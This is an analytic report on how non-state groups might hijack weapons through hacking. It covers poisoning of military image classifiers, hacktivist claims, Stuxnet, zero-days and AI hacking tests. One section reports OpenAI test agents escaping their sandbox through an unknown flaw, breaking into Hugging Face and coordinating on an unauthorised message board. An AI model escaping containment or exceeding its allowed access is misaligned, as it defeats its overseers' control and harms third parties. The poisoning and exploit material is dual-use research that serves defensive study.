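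Researchers usually design a printed pattern using the recognition model they want to mislead or a similar one. An armed group is unlikely to have a weapon's own model unless it captures the weapon intact or has help from an insider. A printed pattern also leaves a vehicle's radar echo and most of its heat unchanged, so a weapon that compares data from several kinds of sensor is harder to mislead.

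### Poisoned training data

An attacker could instead corrupt the images from which the weapon's software learns, before the weapon exists. *AutoDetect* (2025), by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that military developers often start with public image collections or ready-made models because building their own takes so long.

Researchers tested an attack using 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and labelled the objects in them as military trucks. They aimed to make the software identify any object as a military truck when the patch was present, but behave normally otherwise.

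With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, its best success rate was 52%, but the software's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72, which a developer would probably notice. The software also wrongly labeled many unpatched objects as trucks, so some of the apparent successes may not have been caused by the patch.

In other experiments a few dozen poisoned examples were enough, so the amount an attacker needs evidently varies widely with the model and the method. Neither result can be safely applied to a particular weapon.

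The TNO team also built a detector that flags images containing unusual patches. Given one clean and one poisoned image from the military collection, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. Because it relies on visible patches, it would miss poisoning that changes only the labels.

Poisoning can also make a model look better than it is. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a test on radar images of eight types of military ground vehicle. The researchers added a faint texture to the background of each training image, with a different texture for each vehicle type, and left the vehicle unchanged. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on images with the same added textures but only 82% on clean ones.

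A buyer who tested that classifier on images from the poisoned source would expect about one error in 700 images, but it would misclassify more than one in six clean images. Developers therefore need test images from a source that the attacker could not have reached. The attack makes recognition unreliable but does not let anyone choose a target.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who chose the test conditions. DARPA started the SABER programme in 2025 to find out how such attacks would work on a battlefield. According to DARPA's summary, *SABER*, the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and the risks to military systems remain largely unknown.

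SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft the military could deploy within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar round with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that security work had focused too much on the AI model, when an attacker could also target the sensors, data links or surroundings.

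The exercises should therefore be harder to dismiss as laboratory tricks. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles have cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), the drones have ordinary and thermal cameras, and the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about each system, which could help separate what an intelligence service could do from what an insurgent group could do. GAO's examples mostly left that distinction unclear.

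Results will probably take some time. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work should continue into 2028.

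### Does autonomy shrink the attack surface?

The four incidents only partly support the argument that autonomy protects a drone by removing the radio link that outsiders could jam or seize. The Iraqi militants could not have recorded video from a Predator that sent none, but encryption would also have kept the video from them. Autonomy would not have kept the malware out of Creech, because people must still load software and mission data before a flight. At White Sands, the autopilot itself flew the drone down in response to false data. If the Iranian engineer was right about the RQ-170, jamming the link put the autopilot in charge, and the autopilot then followed false signals to Iran.

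In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones. Both have also used drones that lock on to a target in the camera image and fly the last stretch without an operator's control. These drones can still hit the target if jamming cuts the link during that stretch.

A drone that flies without a control link gives attackers no link to seize, but false navigation data can still mislead it. Russia's Shahed attack drones can fly to preset coordinates without an operator, and Ukraine has thrown some of them off course by sending false satellite-navigation signals to their receivers.

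In Ukraine, both sides also protect some drones from radio jamming without making them autonomous. An operator controls the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, instead of by radio. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can still see the target and change course. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every weapon.

Jamming and seizure also call for different remedies. To prevent someone from taking over the link, the drone can authenticate its commands and ignore forgeries. Authentication cannot get a command through jamming, so autonomy is most useful when the enemy can jam the link.

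Without a link, the owner also cannot recall the weapon. How much this matters depends mainly on how long the weapon flies alone. A drone moving at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so an operator would have little time to reconsider even with a link. A loitering munition like the Harpy can search for hours, long enough for a ceasefire to begin or for the owner to discover that someone has tampered with the weapon's software.

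A compromise is to keep a receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. An intruder who forged the order could stop the weapon but not aim it. An enemy could still jam the receiver, so the designers would have to decide whether the weapon should continue or abort when it receives no signal. Jamming can prevent a recall if the weapon continues, and is enough to defeat the weapon if it aborts.

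## What insurgents and hacktivists have achieved

The Iraqi militants who intercepted and recorded video from Predator drones did not control the aircraft. Hacktivists, who hack for political reasons, have since claimed far more, including disrupting Israeli radars and redirecting Iron Dome's missiles, but nobody has confirmed those claims. Their better-documented attacks hit the national railway of Belarus and a phone app that warns of rockets.

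### False alerts in a rocket-warning app

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the pro-Palestinian group AnonGhost sent false alerts through Red Alert, an app that warns people in Israel of incoming rockets. One message read "The Nuclear Bomb is coming", and some alerts came with a swastika, according to *Hacktivists send fake nuclear attack warning via Israeli Red Alert app* (Cluley, 2023). The group had found a flaw in the app's API, the interface through which other programs exchange data with it. *Pro-Palestinian hacktivists disrupt Israeli Red Alert early warning app* (Cyber Daily, 2023) reports that the attackers sent their messages with short scripts.

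The evidence for this attack is good, because security researchers identified the flaw and the false alerts appeared on people's phones. Its reach is less clear, though the internet company Cloudflare (2023) reported that the alerts went to some of the app's users. AnonGhost also claimed to have attacked other warning apps, including a similarly named one that was reportedly working normally on 11 October.

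Kobi Snir, a private developer, built Red Alert, which only passes warnings on to the public. None of the reports suggests that an intruder could have used it to reach a radar or an interceptor battery. The attack could still have led to deaths, because people who have received a false warning may be slower to take shelter when the next real one comes.

### Claims about Israeli radars and interceptors

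Some hackers make the bolder claim that they have entered the air defences themselves, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Several of these claims come from the group Handala. In April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel with more than 300 drones and missiles, Handala announced that it had hacked Israel's radars for the second time and posted screenshots as proof. Croft's *Iranian hackers claim Israeli radar hack, send citizens text threats* found that the coordinates in the screenshots belonged to the Sagrada Família, a church in Spain. The same coordinates are used as an example on a Google Maps help page.

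*How Israel's cyber defenses fared during Iran strikes* (Gedeon, 2024) reports that Israel's cyber agency said it detected "no abnormal online activity" during the attack. The agency had reason to play down a breach, but the Israeli security company Check Point also called the radar claim unverified and understood it to concern civilian radars, not the ones that guide interceptors.

Handala made a similar claim in June 2026, as Iran and Israel exchanged missile strikes. It said that Israeli radars were suffering "widespread and targeted signal disruption". The security company SOCRadar found that the screenshots Handala posted as evidence showed the control panel of an office phone system, including a sample script for routing calls. The screenshots may support Handala's separate claim to have attacked the municipality of Kfar Yona, but they have nothing to do with radar. SOCRadar's *Handala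 Claims It Disrupted Israeli Radar Systems* (2026) adds that a group with access to a radar would have published better evidence if it wanted propaganda, and would have kept the access secret if it wanted to spy.

The claim closest to hijacking came from MONARCH, a pro-Russian group previously called Cardinal. On 12 March 2026, it claimed to have entered Iron Dome's "Southern Command" and to be reducing the radars' sensitivity and redirecting missiles. *Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), a bulletin from the security company ZeroFox, describes the group's claims as "very likely exaggerated" but judges that MONARCH probably did get into some surface-level system. Also on 12 March, the group claimed to control part of the cooling system at a French nuclear power station. Two days earlier, according to ZeroFox's *U.S. Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), it had claimed access to Israel's main nuclear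 research centre. Three such intrusions in three days would be extraordinary even for an intelligence service, and MONARCH is not known to have proved any of them.

Other groups have made similar claims with as little support. *Cyberattacks after US-Israel offensive*, from it-daily, reports that APT Iran and the Cyber Islamic Resistance claimed attacks on several targets, including an Israeli anti-drone system.

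In April 2026, Handala said it had stolen classified files about command centres from PSK Wind Technologies, an Israeli contractor that designs control systems for air defence, and had passed them to allied missile units. bne IntelliNews could not verify this claim (*Iran-linked hackers claim breach of Israeli air defence contractor PSK Wind*, 2026). Handala did publish some material, which Security Affairs' *Pro-Iran Handala group breached Israeli defence contractor PSK Wind Technologies* describes as including internal documents and photographs of sites. If genuine, such files would not give anyone control of a weapon, but they could help an attacker work out how to take control of one.

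### Is Handala a non-state group?

Handala is probably part of the Iranian state, though it presents itself as a group of activists. In March 2026, the US Justice Department seized four websites that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used, two of them under the Handala name. It called the operation "faketivist". The FBI had linked the sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, published by the Israeli think tank JISS, also says that the ministry has run Handala since late 2023. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran and are not neutral sources, but the technical links are evidence for their claim.

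Handala has caused real damage elsewhere. In March 2026, it attacked the American medical-device company Stryker and claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. Stryker confirmed an incident that disrupted its operations. An insurer cited by JISS assessed that the attackers probably used stolen administrators' passwords and then deleted data with the company's own management tools. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's cyber agency, says in Ynet's *As Israel pounds Iran, cyberspace becomes a battlefield of its own* that Handala often recycles old material to create fear.

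Handala's record is therefore poor evidence of what an independent group can do, but better evidence of how hard the target is to hack. The group is backed by an intelligence ministry and wiped a large company's computers, but when it claimed to have disrupted a radar, it could show only a phone menu as proof.

### The railway attacks in Belarus

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans came closer to controlling dangerous machinery than any of the groups that claimed to be inside Israeli radars. They oppose Alexander Lukashenko, the country's authoritarian president. In January 2022, as Russia moved troops into Belarus before invading Ukraine, they encrypted some of the national railway's servers, databases and workstations. They offered to restore the systems if the government released 50 political prisoners in need of medical care and kept Russian troops out, according to The Record's *Cyber Partisans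 hacktivists claim credit for cyberattack on Belarusian Railways*.

The railway partly confirmed the attack. Global Voices' *Belarusian cyberactivists claim railway system hack to protest Russian troop movements* (2022) reports that the railway said electronic tickets were unavailable for "technical reasons". According to NDTV, the group's spokeswoman said the hackers had been able to enter the signalling and control system since December but had left it alone for safety reasons. No outsider could check this claim, and the group could have made it even if it had failed to get in.

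A second attack a month later made it more believable. Three days after the invasion began, the Cyber Partisans said they had stopped trains in three places by disabling railway equipment and forcing the system into "manual control". They said this would slow trains without causing emergencies. In *Hackers in Belarus claim to have disrupted trains*, Gallagher (2022) could not independently verify the claim. A former railway employee told him that the hackers had damaged a traffic-control system, which the railway later restored, and people on Belarusian internet forums described disruption in Minsk.

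The military effect is harder to establish. Gallagher (2022), in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries*, cites the same former employee as saying that the hacking, together with physical sabotage, disrupted the transport of Russian equipment for a week in March. The former employee also acknowledged that the disruption did not stop Russia's operations. He helps run a forum for dissident railway workers, so he is well informed but not impartial. The government met neither of the group's demands.

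There is strong evidence that the group disrupted ticketing and office computers, fair evidence that it disrupted traffic control, and weak evidence that it delayed the Russian army much. Even by its own account, the group only stopped or slowed systems. It did not send a train down a chosen track, which would have required feeding the signalling system false data that the equipment and staff accepted. Railway staff can also handle a failure safely by stopping the trains and directing them by hand, whereas an air-defence battery that stops during a raid leaves the people it protects exposed.

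A member told Gallagher that the group had about 60 people, of whom only about 10 took part in the hacking. Most of the others built tools or analysed data. Former Belarusian police officers from an organisation called ByPol also helped the group, using their knowledge of the government to interpret and authenticate stolen files.

Some observers suspected that a hostile government was behind the Cyber Partisans. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, warned that states can pose as hacktivists but found that this group looked like a "grassroots endeavor". A member of the group denied that any government financed or controlled it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group's independence became harder to define because it exchanged information and access with Ukrainian hackers who said they were working with their own government.

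### No confirmed hijacking

None of these incidents, nor any of the claims about Israeli air defence, is a confirmed case of a non-state group firing or retargeting a military weapon by hacking. This is so even though Israel has been a target of intense hacking, with about 4,800 hostile cyber incidents registered in June 2026, compared with 1,600 in June 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026). There may still have been a case in another country, or one that a government has kept secret.

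Two statements about compromised defence systems do not show that non-state hackers have hijacked a weapon. In June 2025, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that a new method had made Israel's defences "target each other". The Guards, a state force, gave no details (Reuters, 2025). In 1996, the US GAO warned that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. GAO named neither the attackers nor the systems in its later summary, and a computer that supports a weapon may be far removed from the one that fires it.

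### Placing the groups on the Pentagon's scale

The Pentagon's four tiers of attacker (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced) help explain this record. A limited attacker relies on public tools, while a moderate one can write its own malware.

The placements below are estimates from what each group demonstrably did, because the Pentagon has not published ratings for them.

| Group | Most serious effect with reasonable evidence | State ties | Likely tier |
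|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi militants | Recorded unencrypted drone video | Iranian-backed, according to US officials | Limited |
| AnonGhost | Sent false alerts through a civilian app | None established | Limited |
| MONARCH | None | Pro-Russian, but no state control established | Unknown |
| Cyber Partisans | Disrupted a national railway | Suspected by some, denied by the group | Moderate |
| Handala | Disrupted a large company's operations | Iran's intelligence ministry, according to the US | Moderate |

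None of these groups has shown the detailed knowledge of a weapon that marks the advanced tier. But according to GAO's summary of the Pentagon's own tests, testers took control of weapon systems with relatively simple tools. A moderate attacker may be able to do the same if someone gives it the access that the testers had.

Handala may also be capable of more than it has shown. JISS, citing research by Check Point, says the group prefers quick, simple methods, which take fewer resources and carry less risk of exposure. An intelligence service might save its best techniques for operations it never announces.

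### Could only a state do it?

One argument that only states could hijack a weapon is that access is difficult. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, Olejnik quotes a report from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, which found that weapons have "very few points of access" and use "atypical technologies". He accepts that attackers can cross an air gap, but keeping a reliable connection across it for long enough to prepare and carry out an attack is much harder.

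Attackers also need to know how the weapon works, but the manuals and software are usually secret. They would then want to rehearse on a similar radar and fire-control computer, because a mistake on the real ones could alert the crew. A state can buy, capture or steal this equipment and pay engineers to study it for years, while a hacktivist who learned on ordinary office computers has nothing comparable to practise on.

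Iran's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence for this view. Karadi says that Iran has more than 20 organised attack groups and hundreds of smaller teams. In 2026 it had every reason to use them against Israel's interceptors, but its known response was physical. SOCRadar cites a report by JINSA, an American think tank, that Iran fired more than 1,000 ballistic missiles at Israel and that about half carried cluster warheads. Each warhead releases 20 to 80 small bombs at high altitude, so Iran could overload the fire-control computers without hacking them, by suddenly giving them dozens of tracks to evaluate.

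Lindsay's *Iran Is Losing the Cyberwar, Not the Real War* describes the rest of Iran's cyber campaign as crime, propaganda and minor disruption. US Cyber Command helped disrupt communications at the start of the war, but Uren's *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026) argues that such operations can make a significant difference only for a short time once fighting begins. If states with these resources find it hard to affect a war by hacking, a few volunteers seem unlikely to be able to take over a missile battery.

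Most of what a state contributes to an attack is access and knowledge, and a group can sometimes get both from insiders. A disgruntled technician may know the passwords, the layout of the network and the crew's habits. Former police officers helped the Cyber Partisans understand the files the group had stolen. A contractor's engineers may know a weapon's software better than the soldiers who use it, and the engineers' office network may be much easier to break into than the weapon's.

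Iran's intelligence ministry appears to value insiders. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) reports that the ministry uses the Handala brand to solicit espionage and sabotage against people and assets connected with the Israeli and American security services. In October 2026, Handala claimed to have had spies on Israeli bases and said that some were still serving, according to IsraelInfo's *Иранские хакеры уверяют, что проникли на базы ЦАХАЛа* ("Iranian hackers say they got into Israeli army bases"). Like the group's other claims, this one is unproven. But a non-state group could recruit the same way, and ideology or family ties might help it as much as money helps a state.

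Olejnik considers it almost certain that weapons contain vulnerabilities, and he mentions a declassified Pentagon briefing that identified cybersecurity risks in a missile-warning system, a tactical radio, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. In 2016 and 2017, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals soon used some of them. Leaked tools mostly work on common commercial software, so they would be more useful against the networks around a weapon than against the specialised software inside it. Some armed groups can also study real equipment. The Houthis, for example, captured air-defence missiles when they took over much of Yemen's arsenal.

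The claim that only states could do it is therefore too strong. It seems right for a group working entirely from outside, but much less likely to hold for one with a cooperative insider.

Capable groups may also have little reason to spend years trying to take over someone else's missile when they can buy a drone and attach explosives. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, cites a count of 440 cases in which non-state groups used armed drones, nearly all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism, reports that CJM, an al-Qaeda-linked group, called for a "Global Cyber Jihad" in March 2026 and asked its followers for "financial loss and cyber disruptions", which are much easier to cause than a missile hijacking. But Kreps also argues that cheap AI lowers the barrier to more ambitious attacks.

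### What an insider does to the odds

Simple arithmetic shows why insiders matter so much. Suppose that a hijacking has five steps: entering the network, learning how the weapon's software works, reaching the fire-control computer, getting it to accept a false order, and staying unnoticed until the weapon fires. Give an outsider a 50% chance at each step (an invented figure). If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is:

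0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

An insider who provides the access, the knowledge and the route to the computer leaves only two steps to chance:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The insider makes success eight times as likely. The effect is larger when the steps are harder. If each step has a 10% chance of success, an insider's help raises an outsider's chance a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Good technical defences therefore make insiders more valuable to an attacker and staff vetting more important to the defender.

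The steps of a real attack are not independent, however. GAO observes that attackers have more options the more they know about a system, so a single stolen manual could help with several steps. Skill also links the steps. If half of all attackers were experts who succeeded at each step 90% of the time, and the other half were amateurs who succeeded 10% of the time, the average at each step would still be 50%. But an attacker picked at random would have about a 30% chance of completing all five steps, rather than the 3% expected if the steps were independent. Nearly all of that chance would come from the experts, who would complete all five 59% of the time, so an average over all hacktivists would be a poor measure of the danger from the best of them.

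Dependence between steps can also help the defender. If a clumsy entry sets off an alarm and the crew disconnects the network, the chance of success at every later step may fall to nearly zero. An insider can lose his nerve or report the plot. Repeated attempts may not help the attacker either. An attacker who failed because a physical switch disconnected the launcher will keep failing until someone closes the switch, whereas 22 independent attempts with a 3% chance each would give roughly even odds of at least one success.

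## Zero-day flaws and what AI changes for attackers and defenders

The intruders described so far mostly used known weaknesses, such as default passwords, unencrypted video and unpatched flaws. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to work on a patch. Even a crew that installs every update on time has no protection from a patch. These flaws used to be scarce and expensive, which gave states an advantage, but AI systems now find and exploit them, and some capable systems are free to download.

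### From discovery to patch

A zero-day usually starts as a programmer's mistake, which may go unnoticed in the code for years. The first person to find it can report it to the maker, sell it or keep it. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Before AI could help much, writing an exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

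An attacker can lose the use of a zero-day flaw in several ways. Someone else may find the flaw and report it, or a victim may detect an attack and work out how the intruder got in. The maker may also remove the flaw unknowingly while rewriting the code for another reason.

Once the maker learns of the flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, but it remains dangerous until users install the patch, which can take months for a weapon. Attackers can therefore use a flaw both before the maker knows about it and between the patch's release and its installation, and AI affects both periods.

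### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of zero-days being used against machinery. It sabotaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

The computers that programmed the plant's industrial controllers probably had no Internet connection. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Stuxnet reached them through four unpatched flaws in Microsoft software. One let it start automatically from a USB stick, another let it spread across a local network, and two gave it more control over a computer than the user had. It also used a two-year-old flaw, presumably in case some computers lacked the patch. The attackers could not count on sending it orders inside the plant, so they built in everything it needed for the sabotage.

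Stuxnet then altered the instructions in the controllers and hid the changes from anyone who inspected them. The operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges shook apart, according to the website Phreak FM (2026). In a fire-control system, the equivalent would be a radar display that shows an empty sky during a raid.

The flaws got Stuxnet to the controllers, but the attackers also had to know how to break a centrifuge. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides the attack into three layers: the office computers through which the program spread, the controllers it manipulated, and the physical equipment it damaged. An early version interfered with the system that protected groups of centrifuges from excess gas pressure. Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that the control screens routinely showed some as grey dots, even in official press photographs,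 so a few more failures might not have stood out. Weapon crews in the Pentagon's tests similarly dismissed a reboot caused by a red team as one more crash.

Symantec speculated from the program's features that the attackers also needed the plant's design documents, a copy of its equipment for testing, and someone to carry the program in, perhaps unwittingly. The attackers stole digital certificates from two companies to make their software look legitimate. Symantec thought the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers.

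The four flaws were less secret than the term "zero-day" suggests. Other malware had used the USB flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had described the network flaw in April 2009. Microsoft patched the network flaw 17 months later, after Symantec identified it in Stuxnet. Obtaining the flaws may therefore not have been the hardest part of the operation.

Langner argues that similar attacks would not require a state's resources, because the methods are general and people can learn them. His argument is plausible for factories that use common controllers, which anyone can buy and study, but less convincing for a missile battery, because an attacker would struggle to get the equivalent of Symantec's test copy.

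By September 2010, Stuxnet had spread automatically to about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. A group that used the same method against a weapon would risk exposure before the program reached its target.

### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published the first large study of real zero-days. Its researchers had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of which were still publicly unknown. The collection came from a company that sold zero-days to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

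The average flaw lasted 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Other people rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws a year. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of conference slides by one of RAND's authors, repeats this figure.

If that rate is constant, a flaw has a 94.3% chance of getting through each year without anyone else finding it. The chance that it stays private for seven years is:

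0.943⁷ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

If others found half of all flaws each year, the chance would be:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, or less than 1%

Faster discovery is even worse for attacks that combine several flaws, as Stuxnet did. Four independent flaws would have a 79% chance of all staying private for a year at RAND's discovery rate, but a 6% chance if the rate were 50% a year.

The 50% figure is hypothetical, because nobody has published a comparable rate for the AI era. Even RAND's figure is uncertain. It depends on the time interval chosen, and Ablon warns in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the results apply only to collections similar to the one studied. A company that sells exploits probably prefers flaws that others will struggle to find. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that one exploit seller put the average shelf life nearer to one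 year.

A low rediscovery rate supported the case for governments to stockpile zero-days. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, a country can keep one secret with little added risk to its own citizens. That argument would fail at a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, because a rival would soon have many of the same flaws. But rediscovery does not by itself make anyone safer, since the second finder may also be an attacker.

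RAND also found that an exploit's price depends more on its scarcity and value than on the labour involved (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, press release, 2017). If AI makes exploits plentiful, their price should fall, and armed groups that could never have afforded one might be able to buy or make their own.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the first large public test of AI for finding and fixing software flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs, most of which the organisers had seeded with flaws. The systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The average patch took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152.

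The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The news site CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems and embedded devices.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 of the planted flaws and found that many were easy to find. Fuzzing, an established technique that repeatedly feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 under ideal conditions. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, largely because language models could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw. Some of those inputs had to follow complicated file formats that random changes would almost never produce.

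Patching was less reliable. The researchers gave two AI agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked them to fix it. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others slightly changed what the program did. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so agents with current models may do better.

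DARPA has since released all seven systems as open-source software. A company can use them to check its own products, and an attacker can run them on the same public code.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI systems have since shown that they can attack real networks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the models off the Internet.

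In its technical report, OpenAI says the models' agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product for storing software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using passwords or other credentials that third parties had left exposed. OpenAI had not asked for this attack and describes it as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

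This is strong evidence that AI can find a zero-day in commercial software and use it as one step in a longer attack, but weaker evidence that AI can cross an air gap. The agents got out of the sandbox through Artifactory, a shared server they were allowed to use. A truly isolated weapon would have no shared server, so someone would have to carry the malicious code in, as with Stuxnet. But many weapons that officials call isolated exchange data with maintenance computers or other systems, and an agent might exploit any of those links.

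OpenAI warns that attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents. It also concludes that security controls must be independent of one another, which matters more when agents can try many routes at once.

### Models that anyone can download

A hacktivist group could not have used OpenAI's unreleased model. The strength of open-weight models matters more for non-state attackers, because anyone can download, run and modify these models' numerical parameters. A developer can monitor and block users of a model it hosts, but it can't recall a downloaded copy, and the user can remove that copy's safeguards.

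In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released that month, had clear limits. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web pages' code. It never gained full control, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 did better on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the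 whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much stronger. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before publishing the weights in November. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version and 33.3% for K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so an attacker could choose that one instead. The filtering had a limited effect, probably because a model that is good at programming is also good at finding flaws in code.

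In December AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June and keeps under tight control. K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show which is better. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had already done so.

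The simulated networks had no human defenders, so failed attempts had no consequences. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, the first failure might set off an alarm and thwart later attempts. AISI therefore cautions that the results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

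Open-weight models make the Pentagon's distinction between "limited" and "moderate" attackers less clear, because a public tool that writes exploits on request gives limited attackers some of the abilities of moderate ones.

Governments have tried to slow the spread of these abilities. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Mythos. In October China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and limiting exports of AI tools that find flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Such rules can delay access to the next model but can't take back models people have already downloaded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

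### Which results carry over to weapons?

The results apply most directly to ordinary software inside weapons and on the networks around them. GAO's 2018 audit found weapons that used commercial or open-source software, and an attacker can download much of that software and use AI to search it for flaws. Contractors' office networks, which store design documents and updates, also resemble the simulated company networks.

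Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the military had postponed network maintenance for three decades. He added that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold, and that AI could combine seemingly insignificant flaws into an effective attack. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) gives no data to support the tenfold figure. If he is right about combining flaws, the common practice of patching the most serious ones first offers less protection than it used to.

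The results are much weaker evidence about specialised fire-control software, because its code is secret. In DARPA's contest, the systems had the source code, the tools to build each program and ready-made test programs that fed it input. The organisers did not score five projects that lacked such test programs. They included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, networking software for such devices. These two are more like the software in a weapon than most of the scored projects are.

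Keeping source code secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker who captures or steals equipment may be able to extract the compiled program, the version that the computer runs. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems found and exploited flaws in compiled programs. But the organisers had written those programs for the contest, to run on a purpose-built operating system. The software in a real weapon is larger and depends on the weapon's radar, launcher and other hardware.

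Lack of access to the hardware is probably the bigger obstacle. An AI agent that attacks a web browser can try an exploit, see what happens and try again thousands of times. An agent that had a missile battery's code but not the battery itself would have to build a simulation, and couldn't be sure that it behaved like the real radar. Stuxnet's creators apparently solved this problem by testing on a copy of the target plant's equipment. AI can reduce the number of programmers needed for such an operation, but it can't give attackers access to a radar or a secret manual.

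AI may still help an attacker who has already obtained some of these things. A model can read thousands of stolen pages, explain unfamiliar code and suggest which parts to test. A non-state group with one cooperative technician might need fewer specialists to use the technician's knowledge.

The step from breaking into a computer to causing a chosen physical effect remains poorly tested. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argued that AI could already carry out or support each stage of a cyberattack, but considered it weakest at the last stage, achieving the attacker's goal. The agents at Hugging Face have since shown that AI can connect many of the stages. But their goal was on a computer, and they did not have to make a physical machine behave in a particular way while its operators watched.

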